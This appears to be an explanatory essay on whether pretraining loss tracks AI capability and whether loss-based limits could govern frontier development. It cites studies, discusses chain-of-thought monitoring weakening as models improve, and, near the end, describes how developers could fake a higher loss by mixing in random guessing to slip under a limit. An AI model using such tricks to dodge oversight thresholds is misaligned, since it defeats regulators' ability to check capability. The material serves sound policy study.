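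Reinforcement learning could make a model much better at multi-step problems without changing the pretraining loss of its base model. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 95% of the time, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. It solves the problem 36% of the time. If reinforcement learning teaches it to check its work and fix four out of five errors, it gets 99% of the steps right and solves the problem 82% of the time.

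The main source of OpenAI's progress may have switched to pretraining. Mowshowitz argues that from 2023 to late 2025, progress came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If pretraining then sped up while these other gains slowed, a combined score could have kept rising at a steady rate. METR presents its explanation only as a possibility, in a kind of note that gets less review than its reports.

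In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but also says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities with almost no change in loss. Pachocki likewise acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

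Ivanov tried to measure how much of models' progress isn't reflected in their pretraining loss. The study used 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss (corrected for the tokeniser) and its release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) didn't require any fall in loss.

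The release date in this calculation represents everything except base-model loss, including better reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading labs' closed models. Still, the result suggests that loss and later training both matter a lot, which is consistent with METR's explanation.

Even for a base model, a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that when a model becomes more confident, its loss improves only if its accuracy rises enough to justify that confidence. Suppose one model's top choice is right for 8 tokens out of 10. It gives each of those 8 a probability of 0.9 and the correct token in the other two cases 0.01, so its average loss is 1.01. A more cautious model is right for 7, gives each of them 0.6, and gives the correct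 token in the other three cases 0.3. Its loss is 0.72, although it is less accurate. This mismatch matters most when models are badly overconfident, which is less of a problem for base models. On exam questions, OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

Loss can still help forecast ability. Mayilvahanan and Du found in separate studies that average performance follows loss closely when the training data stays the same. But OpenAI's 13 models differ in data, architecture and date, so a point on its chart doesn't correspond to a fixed set of abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

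### Limits based on loss

Pachocki proposes that AI developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. One such milestone could be a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects this and other current checks to become less reliable as loss falls.

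The main advantage of a limit on loss is that it would apply however developers reached that loss, even if AI systems had found the improvements to the training recipe. A limit on training compute gets weaker as recipes improve, by roughly a factor of three a year at the estimated pace.

However, it would not restrict later training. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading laboratories, freezing base-model loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers would have a strong reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Ivanov doesn't consider this a decisive objection, since slowing progress by half might be better than doing nothing.

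Developers could also make a model's loss look higher than it is. Suppose they mix its predictions with 10% random guessing spread evenly over the vocabulary. The probability of the correct token falls by at most a tenth, which adds at most 0.105 to the loss, but the model still ranks the tokens in the same order and has the same first choice. A model with a loss of 0.65 could then show about 0.75 and appear to be on the safe side of a limit of 0.70. An inspector who could examine the model would probably catch such a crude trick, but there may be subtler ones.

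Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment under Davidmanheim's post, thinks loss is easy to manipulate in this way. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough, and would prefer to stop all training until there are agreed rules. Stein-Perlman's broader objection is that developers would keep making research progress while they waited at the limit. If the agreement then broke down, they could use all of that progress at once, much as OpenAI may have done with its backlog in 2026. No one yet has a good way to show that resuming is safe, either. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or require a delay before developers deploy new models.
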